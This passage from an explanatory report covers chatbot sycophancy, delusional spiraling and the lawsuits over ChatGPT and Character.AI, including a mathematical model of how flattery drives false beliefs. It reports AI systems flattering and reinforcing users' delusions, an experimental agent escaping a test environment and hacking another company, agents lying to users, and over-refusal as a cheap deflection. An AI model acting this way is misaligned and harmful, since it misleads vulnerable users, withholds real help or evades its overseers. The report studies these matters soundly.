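| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

This comparison comes close to separating the effect of guardrails from that of the model's disposition. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was 42% lower in the app than through the API, and its referral score was 40 times as high. Changing the model reduced harmful behaviour more. Through the API, GPT-5's harmful score was 85% lower than GPT-4o's. GPT-5 did no better in the app than through the API, and the differences between its app and API scores could be due to chance, since there were only 14 conversations in each condition.

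GPT-4o's advantage in the app also faded as conversations went on. Through the API, the model reinforced delusions heavily from the start. In the app it began better but got worse, and after about 15 exchanges the two were alike. One assistant noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help early on and then, from around the seventh turn, "started to escalate rapidly". GPT-5 referred users to help about as often as GPT-4o in the app, but more often towards the end of the conversation, when a person whose delusions are getting worse needs it most.

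The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI describes the API versions as the models used in ChatGPT, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the API and ChatGPT versions could differ in fine-tuning as well as in prompts and filters. The graders agreed only moderately with each other. The tests also left out ChatGPT's memory, and 20 exchanges is short compared with the conversations in the lawsuits.

The audit also provides some outside evidence that the October retraining reduced harmful behaviour. Shortly after GPT-5's launch, tests for an existing benchmark used the same 14 scenarios through the API and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By early October the proportions had roughly reversed. The timing fits OpenAI's update of 3 October, though the company could have made other changes since the launch. The API model's name had not changed, so someone still relying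 on the August result in October could easily have missed that it was out of date.

### Sympathy and agreement

Retraining has to target the right behaviour, which may not be warmth. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina and Nihalani, 2026) found that models' safety interventions could fall by a factor of up to 4.5 when distressed users were also deluded. At worst, a model that steered 45 of 100 distressed users towards help might do so for only 10 of 100 who were also deluded. The failures tracked how many of the user's premises the model had accepted, not how sympathetic it was.

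When Aquilina and Nihalani prompted models to assess the user's distress, the models did worse with deluded users, perhaps because someone thrilled by a revelation does not sound distressed. A prompt that warned about delusions and spelled out how to respond closed the gap. However, a classifier has to detect the delusion first, and it was unreliable on the models that most needed the prompt.

Sympathy and agreement can also vary separately in ordinary emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist, and two other models scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more comforting. But as a friend, GPT-5.6 endorsed the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more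 often than as a therapist, and it offered alternative views less often. A short instruction produced this difference, although the average shifts were modest and the study covered only first replies.

Chi and colleagues also asked 94 ordinary people to judge some of the replies. By majority vote, they noticed only 18 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. They rated the friend and the therapist as about equally helpful. This is a problem for any company that trains on users' ratings, because people can't mark down behaviour they don't notice. The trained raters also agreed with each other less about endorsement than about comfort, so instructions for a better grader would be hard to write.

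### How a rational user can spiral

Two common proposals are to make chatbots stick to true facts and to warn users that chatbots flatter. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested both with a mathematical model of a conversation. An ideal Bayesian changes their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

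Suppose a user is unsure whether vaccines are dangerous and gives it a probability of 0.5. In the model, vaccines are in fact safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing "dangerous" with a probability equal to her current belief.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each points to the truth with probability 0.6 and to the false claim with probability 0.4.
3. With probability π the chatbot flatters, reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
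4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Say she voices a worry and the chatbot flatters her by reporting evidence of danger. She would expect such a report 60% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40% of the time if they were safe, so her new belief is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60.

A second such report raises it to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, so she passes 99% confidence once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety.

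The conversation feeds on itself because her belief affects what she says next. The chance that the next report supports the false claim is

π × her belief + (1 − π) × 0.4.

If the chatbot flatters half the time, this chance is 45% when her belief is 0.5, 50% when it is 0.6 and about 55% when it is 0.69. The reports therefore tend to bring her back to the truth when her belief is below 0.6 and push her further away when it is above. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models flatter in 50% to 70% of replies. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot always flattered. Even when π was 0.1, it happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

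The first remedy, barring the chatbot from inventing evidence, reduced the number of spirals but did not end them, because a chatbot can still choose which truths to report. If a randomly chosen piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim, the chance that at least one piece supports it is 64% with two pieces (1 − 0.6²) and over 99% with ten. A chatbot that can search the web would therefore nearly always find something true that pleases the user.

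The second remedy is to tell the user that the chatbot may flatter her. She then has to work out how much it flatters as well as whether vaccines are dangerous. The warning helped a great deal, and the most sycophantic chatbots became less effective because she caught on. But spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. It is hard to distinguish a chatbot that sometimes flatters her from an honest one that happens to have evidence on her side. Combining the remedies did not solve the problem either. Against a warned user, selecting true facts worked better for the chatbot than inventing false ones, probably because it leaves fewer signs of flattery.

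The model leaves out friends, newspapers and second chatbots, though a second chatbot helped Brooks escape. The unwarned user also updates her beliefs rationally but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The result for the warned user is therefore more interesting, and real cases resemble it. Brooks came to suspect his chatbot of flattery but carried on, as did Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. π is the only quantity in the model that retraining can lower, and source citations and warning labels do not change it.

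### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI has also tried removing a model. It first removed GPT-4o in August 2025 but announced its return just over 24 hours later, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases such as "good question". Its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. That is plausible, since a chatbot can be friendly without accepting a user's false premises.

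OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after rolling back the flattering update. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though at ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI said business customers could use it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. The model initially stayed available through the API, where the audit had found its worst behaviour, so other companies could still build products on it.

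Retiring a model is the closest thing to a product recall in these cases, and it does not depend on detecting users' distress. But it protects people only if the replacement is safer. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses". Some of that caution was probably unnecessary refusal, but some may have been the pushback that a deluded user needs.

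### Whether the repairs carry over

The large drops after retraining are good evidence that developers can correct a fault they have identified. To test whether they fix only known symptoms, researchers need results from conversations the developers were not working on.

OpenAI's October figures show changes in other areas besides the improvements for people in distress. The share of replies that avoided disallowed content rose from 72% to 80% on non-violent crime and from 78.5% to 91% on sexual exploitation, but fell from 93.3% to 92.5% on extremism. The model's error rate on a factual quiz rose from 49% to 52%. The gains could mean that teaching a model to be careful with vulnerable people makes it somewhat safer in general, or that OpenAI trained on those other subjects in the same update. None of the figures covers agents.

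The audit suggests the opposite. In the app, GPT-4o's helpful behaviour outweighed the harmful in three of five conversations about mania or psychosis but in none of the five about conspiracy theories. Its safeguards apparently worked better when a user sounded ill. GPT-5 was more consistent across those two groups, but in open-ended intellectual conversations it behaved much more like GPT-4o. The evidence for this last finding is weak because it comes from at most four conversations, but Brooks's delusion grew out of a conversation of this kind.

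Results for other companies are also uneven. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, tested how models' replies to delusions change as a conversation gets longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 intervened consistently throughout, according to PC Gamer. Google's Gemini tried to reduce harm but often argued from within the delusion, Futurism reports. When a user described suicide as transcendence, it objected on the delusion's own terms, contrary to clinical advice. xAI's Grok elaborated on users' delusions.

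These results favour the product-safety view that companies can repair the fault, and the alignment view that guardrails are not enough. GPT-4o's guardrails lost their effect within 20 exchanges, while changing the model made a large difference. Supporters of the product-safety view can still call retraining a design change, which is reasonable given the experience with GPT-5. The alignment view is left with the narrower claim that developers have mostly fixed the conversations they have studied, and that flattery persists in others, such as those about conspiracies and grand theories.

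## Whether a language model can have a design defect in law

A model that reinforces users' delusions may have had a design defect before retraining, if retraining counts as a design change. But "design defect" has a technical meaning in American law, and a plaintiff must prove much more than that the model behaved badly.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Product liability law lets people injured by a product claim compensation from the company that made or sold it. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it in cases about cars, tools and drugs. A negligence claim succeeds only if the company was careless. Under strict liability, which California's Supreme Court adopted in 1963 in a case about a power tool, the company must pay if a defect in the product caused the injury, even if the company was careful.

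A product has a manufacturing defect if one unit departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack. It has a design defect if every unit follows the design but the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, like a mower with no blade guard. A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a risk that it should have known about and that users would not notice.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is typical of how lawyers apply these categories to ChatGPT. It pleads design defect and failure to warn twice each, once under strict liability and once as negligence. It also claims negligent undertaking, which means volunteering to protect someone and then doing it carelessly. It does not claim a manufacturing defect, probably because everyone who uses a given version of a model gets the same weights. A lawyer who took the alignment view might argue that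 the Model Spec is OpenAI's intended design and that a reply encouraging suicide departs from it. A plaintiff with a manufacturing claim would not have to propose a safer design. But a court would probably answer that a fault in every copy is a fault in the design. Design-defect law does not require intent, so plaintiffs don't need to show that OpenAI wanted a flattering model.

Juries can judge a design in two ways. Under one, the consumer-expectations test, they ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary person would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Few parents would expect a homework helper to encourage a child's suicide, so this test seems to favour families. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited it to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that most people have no idea how safe a language model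 can be, and that anyone who uses ChatGPT knows it makes mistakes.

Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the dangers of the design against its benefits. In many states the plaintiff must also identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a change that would have reduced the harm and that the company could have made at the time at an acceptable cost. Plaintiffs have an easier task in California. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they have been able to use either test, and under risk-utility they need only show that the design caused the injury. The company must then prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

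### A risk-utility calculation

Suppose a chatbot contributes to 20 serious injuries a year, which a jury values at $5 million each. The company could have added a system that checks whole conversations for signs of crisis, and the system would have prevented 12 of the injuries. It would cost $15 million a year to run and would wrongly interrupt 2 million harmless conversations, at a cost to users of about $10 each in lost help. All these numbers are invented. Leaving the system out is unreasonable if

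injuries prevented × cost of each > running cost + cost to users.

The left side is 12 × $5 million = $60 million, and the right side is $15 million + $20 million = $35 million, so the chatbot has a design defect. If the system wrongly interrupted 5 million conversations, the right side would be $65 million and the company would win. The company would also win if the system prevented only six injuries, because the left side would fall to $30 million.

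Jurors seldom do this arithmetic, but the lawyers argue about the same quantities. The number of false alarms can decide the result, and usually only the company knows that number. California's rule that the company must prove the design's benefits outweigh its risks therefore matters a lot when the evidence is thin.

The comparison is between the chatbot with the system and the chatbot without it. People would get nearly all of ChatGPT's enormous value either way, so that value doesn't favor either version.

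### The ruling in Garcia

A court has to accept that a chatbot is a product before it can find a design defect in one. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, considered the question on 21 May 2025, when she ruled on the companies' request to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about why Sewell Setzer died.

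Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Florida's courts follow a well-known summary of tort law that gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the word. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words and images as products. One court had refused to do so when a mother blamed a video game for the stabbing of her son, and another had refused in a case about Dungeons & Dragons books. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by a person hit by a Lyft driver. The plaintiff claimed that the app had distracted the driver, so the complaint was about the app itself and not about any idea expressed in it.

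Conway divided Garcia's allegations along the same line. Some concerned content, including sexual conversations and characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned design choices, namely that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users screen out indecent content. Conway held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She did not hold that the language model, or the text it writes, is a product.

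The companies' main defence was the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Conway decided that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, as a beer seller had been allowed to argue for its customers' rights in an earlier case. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media companies that moderate posts. Barrett had questioned whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company asks an AI to remove "hateful" posts. Conway thought the characters' replies were more like that kind of AI moderation than like a film or a book, in which someone has chosen the message.

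She also found that Garcia had a plausible negligence claim. The company never had custody of Setzer the way a hospital has custody of a patient, but Conway reasoned that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. According to the law firm K&L Gates (2026), the ruling also let claims proceed against Google as the supplier of the underlying technology.

### Objections to the ruling

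Critics think Conway's distinction between the app and its words fails. A commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the case "boils down to whether a chatbot's speech" caused harm, however Garcia's lawyers framed it. The Lyft comparison supports this criticism. A badly timed notification can distract a driver whatever its content, but a character's stutter or typing indicator hurts nobody unless the character also says something harmful. Conway answered that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. By that reasoning, though, almost any complaint about content could become a complaint about design. A video game, for example, can show violence only if its makers built it that way.

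A better defence of the ruling is that a person wrote the video game's script, but nobody at Character.AI wrote the messages to Setzer. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no person expresses their own views through a model's output. Salib was mainly concerned with laws against dangerous uses of AI, so whether courts treat model outputs as protected speech will affect rules about advanced systems as well as suits over companion chatbots.

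A company that says nobody chose the harmful sentence has a harder time claiming it as the company's own speech, while a plaintiff who attributes the sentence to deliberate choices makes it look more like something the company meant to express. Defendants can avoid this problem by relying on users' right to receive information, since a reader may want a text whoever or whatever produced it. FIRE (2025), a free-speech organisation, supported an appeal against Conway's ruling. It warned that if AI output has no protection, the government will have almost limitless power over what chatbots may tell people, and that lawsuits could push developers to remove unpopular views.

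The law professor Eric Goldman is also sceptical. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he suggests that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, though he also raises the possibility that lawsuits will destroy the AI industry.

### The settlements and the California cases

No appeals court ruled on the argument, because the parties settled. In January 2026 reporters learned that settlements were close in Garcia's case and others, including the one that Cynthia Montoya of Colorado brought over the death of her daughter Juliana. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026), written for AEI, names Character Technologies, its two founders and Google among the likely parties. The families' lawyers and Character.AI issued a joint statement praising the company's work on teenage safety. Clay Calvert, who believes the First Amendment protects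 chatbot output, writes that the settlements left undecided whether chatbots are products or services, what role they play in a particular suicide, and whether their output is protected speech. Conway's order is one trial judge's preliminary view, and other courts do not have to follow it.

Most of the suits against OpenAI are in California. In early February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate 12 of them, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 and reported that one plaintiffs' lawyer had objected. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the exchange of evidence and the legal questions the suits share. Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own case and must prove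 its own injury.

The group, titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, includes the suits of Allan Brooks and Hannah Madden and those over the deaths of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey and Joe Ceccanti. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in October 2026, on top of a dozen earlier ones, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the organisation expects the new ones to join the group. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the suits as arising from GPT-4o and as raising common questions of law and fact.

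Murphy put the coordinated cases on hold until a trial judge was assigned, which left them without a trial date. Iowa's government later recommended hiring outside lawyers for a possible case against OpenAI, who would be paid a share of anything they won. The Iowa Attorney General's request described the claims as novel and said they had never reached judgment in any court.

OpenAI also faces suits on behalf of people who may never have used ChatGPT. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that OpenAI sold "a defective product that validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother" (Fortune, 2025). Strict liability can cover such victims. Florida's Supreme Court, for example, extended it to bystanders in a 1970s case about a construction vehicle. Proving responsibility is harder when another person committed the violence. In a suit over the 2025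 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Why a language model fits the idea badly

Even if a chatbot is a product, its defect would be hard to identify. A mower without a guard is dangerous in the same way every time, but a language model picks each word partly at random, so one user may get good advice and another a terrible reply to the same message. A laboratory that sent a message 100 times and saw no bad reply could conclude only that the rate of bad replies to that message was probably below 3%.

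A rate also depends on whether people count replies or users. If one reply in a thousand is dangerous, someone who receives 300 replies a day has a 26% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply each day (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). OpenAI could accurately report the figure for replies, and a plaintiff could accurately report the figure for heavy users.

ChatGPT also has no single purpose. Jurors can ask whether a mower cuts grass safely, but people use ChatGPT to write code, practise Spanish and talk about their marriages. A change that makes it safer for someone in crisis could make it worse for a novelist writing about suicide. Jurors who compare two versions, as in the calculation above, don't have to estimate ChatGPT's total value, but they must still weigh one group's safety against another group's convenience.

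Finally, nobody can point to the part of a language model that makes it write a harmful sentence, as engineers usually can with the part of a drawing that makes a mower dangerous, because the sentence comes from billions of weights that no person set. Jacob Irwin was treated in hospital for mania and psychosis. His lawyers write in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that what happened to him was "not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case", and they allege deliberate choices by OpenAI. A jury would still need to connect those choices to the replies he received.

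### Rates, features and safer models

Plaintiffs can answer that many ordinary defects only cause harm some of the time. If a car's fuel tank ruptures in one rear-end collision out of fifty, the other 49 drivers had the same defective tank. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), the law professor Mark Geistfeld similarly argued that because every self-driving car in a fleet runs the same code, courts could judge the design by the whole fleet's safety record instead of reconstructing each decision the software made. A chatbot also runs on the same weights for all its users, so courts could judge it by its record across many conversations. But crashes are easy to count and compare with those of human drivers, while there is no agreed count of the harm from conversations.

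No law sets the percentage of bad replies that makes a chatbot defective, so jurors need something to compare its rate with. The obvious comparison is a safer model, which can also help to prove causation. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous reply to 5% of messages of a certain kind and a safer version would have done so for 2%. Then (5 − 2) / 5, or 60%, of the dangerous replies would not have occurred with the safer version. Civil courts ask whether something is more likely than not, so proof that a safer version cuts the rate by more than half would meet that standard. Some American courts similarly ask whether a drug more than doubled the risk of an illness. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the reply contributed to the death, and as Calvert points out, many factors influence a suicide.

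The safer model must have been available at the time. GPT-5.4 feeds delusions far less often than GPT-4o, but it did not exist when Raine died. Shamblin's family alleges that ChatGPT harmed him after its upgrade to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025), and that timing suggests a comparison with the previous model. In the *DelusionEval* replays, the older GPT-4 Turbo produced delusional content about 35% less often than GPT-4o. Because that reduction is less than half, it would not meet the more-likely-than-not standard by itself. The result could be different for conversations about suicide. People harmed by GPT-4o after August 2025 have a much stronger argument, because OpenAI was selling GPT-5 at the same time.

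Courts often bar evidence that a company fixed a product after an injury, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. But California's Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this bar does not apply in strict liability cases. Lawyers in the coordinated cases may therefore be able to use OpenAI's retraining figures to show that a safer design was possible, though a federal court would normally exclude the figures for that purpose.

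Plaintiffs can also attack features that the company clearly chose. This approach worked in *Garcia*, and it avoids arguments about randomness, because an app without an age check lacks one in every conversation. It is less useful for flattery, which comes from the model's weights. Lawyers then have to go back to the training and argue, for example, that OpenAI chose to reward responses that users gave a thumbs-up and chose not to test for sycophancy before release. K&L Gates describes this as plaintiffs recasting "bad outputs" as claims about AI architecture. OpenAI's published account of the April 2025 update gives them unusually good evidence, but it covers only that update, which came out after Raine's death.

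The strongest claims combine these arguments. They identify a specific choice in training or product design, the higher rate of dangerous replies that followed, and an alternative the company already had. Such claims are coherent, and resolving them would depend on much the same measurements that alignment researchers make. The law would treat a training failure as a defect whether or not it was also a case of misalignment.

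### The state lawsuits

Several states were already investigating OpenAI by June 2026, when they sent it a subpoena as it prepared to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue the company. Its complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (Florida Attorney General, 2026), also names Sam Altman. The suit has ten counts, including strict liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, and it uses Adam Raine's death to illustrate the danger to minors, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida also wants a court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, and OpenAI has been trying to keep the case away from a state jury (Tom's Hardware).

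On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits against OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. They coordinated the filings and share the same lawyers, and long passages are identical. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. A secondary charge is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

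The main charge is in some ways easier to prove than a design defect. Under consumer protection law, a state can usually win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death or that anyone could have built a safer model. The charge also poses less of a First Amendment problem, because the disputed statements are OpenAI's advertising and public promises rather than the chatbot's replies.

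The states allege many harms, including encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, paranoia and delusions, and poor tax advice. Arizona, like the Raines, alleges that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. The states also describe AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A single sentence in Idaho's complaint mentions both "lost loved ones" and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse."

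The agents' misconduct centres on an incident in July 2026, when an experimental OpenAI agent exploited a software flaw to escape from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fifteen states led by Iowa then demanded an explanation, complaining that OpenAI had never confirmed that the test environment was in fact isolated (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). Iowa's October suit includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Product liability would be a poor fit for that count, because nobody had bought the agent that escaped and Hugging Face was not its customer.

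OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. In the same statement, it said that it was reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident. OpenAI thus treated the children's cases as a matter of product protections and the agents' conduct as misalignment, which roughly matches the product-safety view.

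### Are the two subjects related?

The state suits make it harder to claim that chatbot deaths and misbehaving agents are unrelated, but the only link they suggest, if the allegations are right, is in OpenAI's management. The states' theory requires only that one company promised safety, tested too little and rushed out its products, not that the harms share a cause in training. The same promises can be false about both a companion for lonely teenagers and an agent that hacks computers. On this account, OpenAI would have made similar mistakes when it launched GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy and when it later ran a dangerous agent in an environment it had not checked.

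A link of this kind matters to anyone deciding how far to trust OpenAI with more capable systems. It adds little to the evidence about training, because a car company can cut corners on both brakes and paint without the two sharing an engineering fault. The eight suits are also not independent judgements, since the same lawyers wrote much of the text. Iowa's lawyers pleaded the agent tests separately, treating them as a distinct legal wrong.

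A later lawsuit about AI agents relies on the same California statute that the Raines cite over their son's death, according to MLex's *Matthew and Maria Raine*. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and the child-safety group Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) concerns agents that acted without human control. Its examples include an alleged false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The plaintiffs want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The statute bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices of nearly any kind, so its use in both cases does not imply that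 the harms are alike. But a ruling on what counts as an unfair way to release a chatbot could influence a case about agents.

### New product liability statutes

Legislators can settle some of these questions before judges do. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when one causes harm. It has not become law, and will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends. The act would settle whether AI systems are products or services, but judges would still have to decide what makes a model defective, and no statute can override the First Amendment.

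The European Union has gone further. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive defines software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a user with a diagnosed psychotic episode could have a claim without any physical injury. The directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products will stay under a 1985 directive. Each member state has to pass national laws to implement the new rules.

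A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard resembles the American consumer-expectations test, and claimants do not have to propose an alternative design. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, and the effect of any ability to learn after release. Developers can also be responsible for defects they introduce through updates, which would cover something like the April 2025 change to GPT-4o.

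The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant documents if the claimant has a plausible case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. A family might therefore win without being able to show why a model wrote a particular sentence. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and in most member states it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak for sycophancy, which researchers had described well before 2025.

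Judges in Europe will still face a version of Conway's problem. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. A chatbot maker could argue that harmful advice is information, and a claimant could answer that the software which generated it is the product. Europe's top court similarly held in 2021 that a newspaper was not liable as a producer for inaccurate health advice in its printed pages. But a chatbot, unlike a newspaper column, adapts its reply to the person asking.

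The directive also applies to agents. Someone whose personal files an agent destroyed could claim for the loss, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws.

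## What liability has made companies change

Damages compensate people a chatbot has harmed, but they protect other users only if the threat of having to pay changes how companies build chatbots. A company could respond by training its model to help distressed people better or to avoid conversations with them. Avoidance is cheaper but can cause over-refusal, where the model refuses or deflects requests it could have answered safely and usefully.

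### Why a crisis-line message can be the cheapest reply

Someone harmed after a long conversation can sue and use the transcript as evidence, but someone who needed a good conversation and got only a hotline number has no practical claim and may never know what they missed. Almost nobody sues a company for having too many safeguards, though jurors may consider the inconvenience of false alarms when deciding whether a company should have added one.

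The table shows how this could affect a company's choice. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. They assume that users lose help worth $40 million if the chatbot only gives out a crisis line number.

| Company's choice | Cost of the change | Damages | Total now | Total if courts also charged for lost help | Total if passing a test cut damages by 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
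| Leave the model as it is | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Give a crisis line and end the conversation | 1 | 15 | 16 | 56 | 16 |
| Retrain the model and test it in long conversations | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 15 |

If nobody could sue, the company would consider only the cost of making a change and would leave its model alone. The threat of damages makes doing nothing the most expensive choice, but the company then picks the crisis line at $16 million over retraining at $30 million. It pays less in damages with the crisis line because short conversations give lawyers little to quote.

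If the company had to pay for the lost help, it would choose retraining, because the crisis line would then cost 16 + 40 = $56 million. It would also choose retraining if passing an independent test cut its damages by three quarters, because retraining would then cost 10 + 5 = $15 million, compared with $16 million for the crisis line. A discount below 70% would leave the crisis line cheaper. Courts can hardly charge for lost help when nobody can identify the people who would have benefited, but legislators could enact the testing discount.

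Deflection can also cost a company customers. If the crisis-line policy drove away more than $14 million in business, the company would retrain its model even under present law. OpenAI's promise in February 2026 to make ChatGPT less preachy suggests that companies do respond to this pressure, though customers who dislike caution may also like flattery.

Damages have less effect on small companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), an article about AI legal advice, cites the legal scholar Steven Shavell's argument that companies ignore any liability beyond what they can pay. A companion-app start-up with $5 million would lose all of it whether it left its model alone or spent $1 million on a crisis line and the rest on damages, so it has no financial reason to change anything.

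### The argument for less liability

Jess Miers, who teaches law at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that companies cannot prevent every suicide, so a law that holds them liable for failing makes any conversation about distress a risk. They expect companies to respond by pushing the 988 crisis line at people who never mentioned suicide, or by cutting conversations off. They point to social media companies, which responded to similar pressure by hiding or banning discussion of suicide.

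They also think such a response would destroy a lot of the good chatbots do. In a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. This is a reason to take the benefits seriously, but it is weak evidence of their size, because the study relied on users' own accounts and could not survey anyone who had died.

Miers and Yeh suggest a shield like Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. In the invented example, a complete shield would reduce the damages column to zero, and the company would leave its model as it is, though reputation, conscience or customers might still push it to improve. A shield limited to companies that pass a test would keep more of the pressure to improve.

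Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* adds that a company could be sued however its chatbot responds, even if it refuses to talk or calls the police. In a comment on the article, its author concedes that a court would probably not hold a company liable for declining to advise, though the claim might last long enough to force a small company to settle. If a court would rule that way, declining is legally safer, which supports the prediction that companies will deflect. The author also accepts that new laws have not yet stopped Google and OpenAI from improving their models.

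The article defends Nomi, a companion app whose characters stay in role during a crisis because users trust them. Nomi's founder, Alex Cardinell, says the app still refers people to crisis resources when needed. Trust probably does make advice easier to accept, but Sewell Setzer also trusted the character he was talking to in his last conversation. A character that stays in role can miss or encourage an intention that a plain assistant might question.

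Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a review which found that about half of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before their death. It argues that if psychiatrists cannot predict a suicide, plaintiffs should not claim to know that a chatbot caused one. This is a good objection to confident claims about a single death, but a weaker reason to excuse a company's conduct, because a company can avoid encouraging suicide without predicting who will die. Adam Raine had also told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts.

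### Whether crisis-line messages help

The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which found less suicidal distress after the calls. Some callers would have calmed down anyway, so the lines may not account for all of the improvement.

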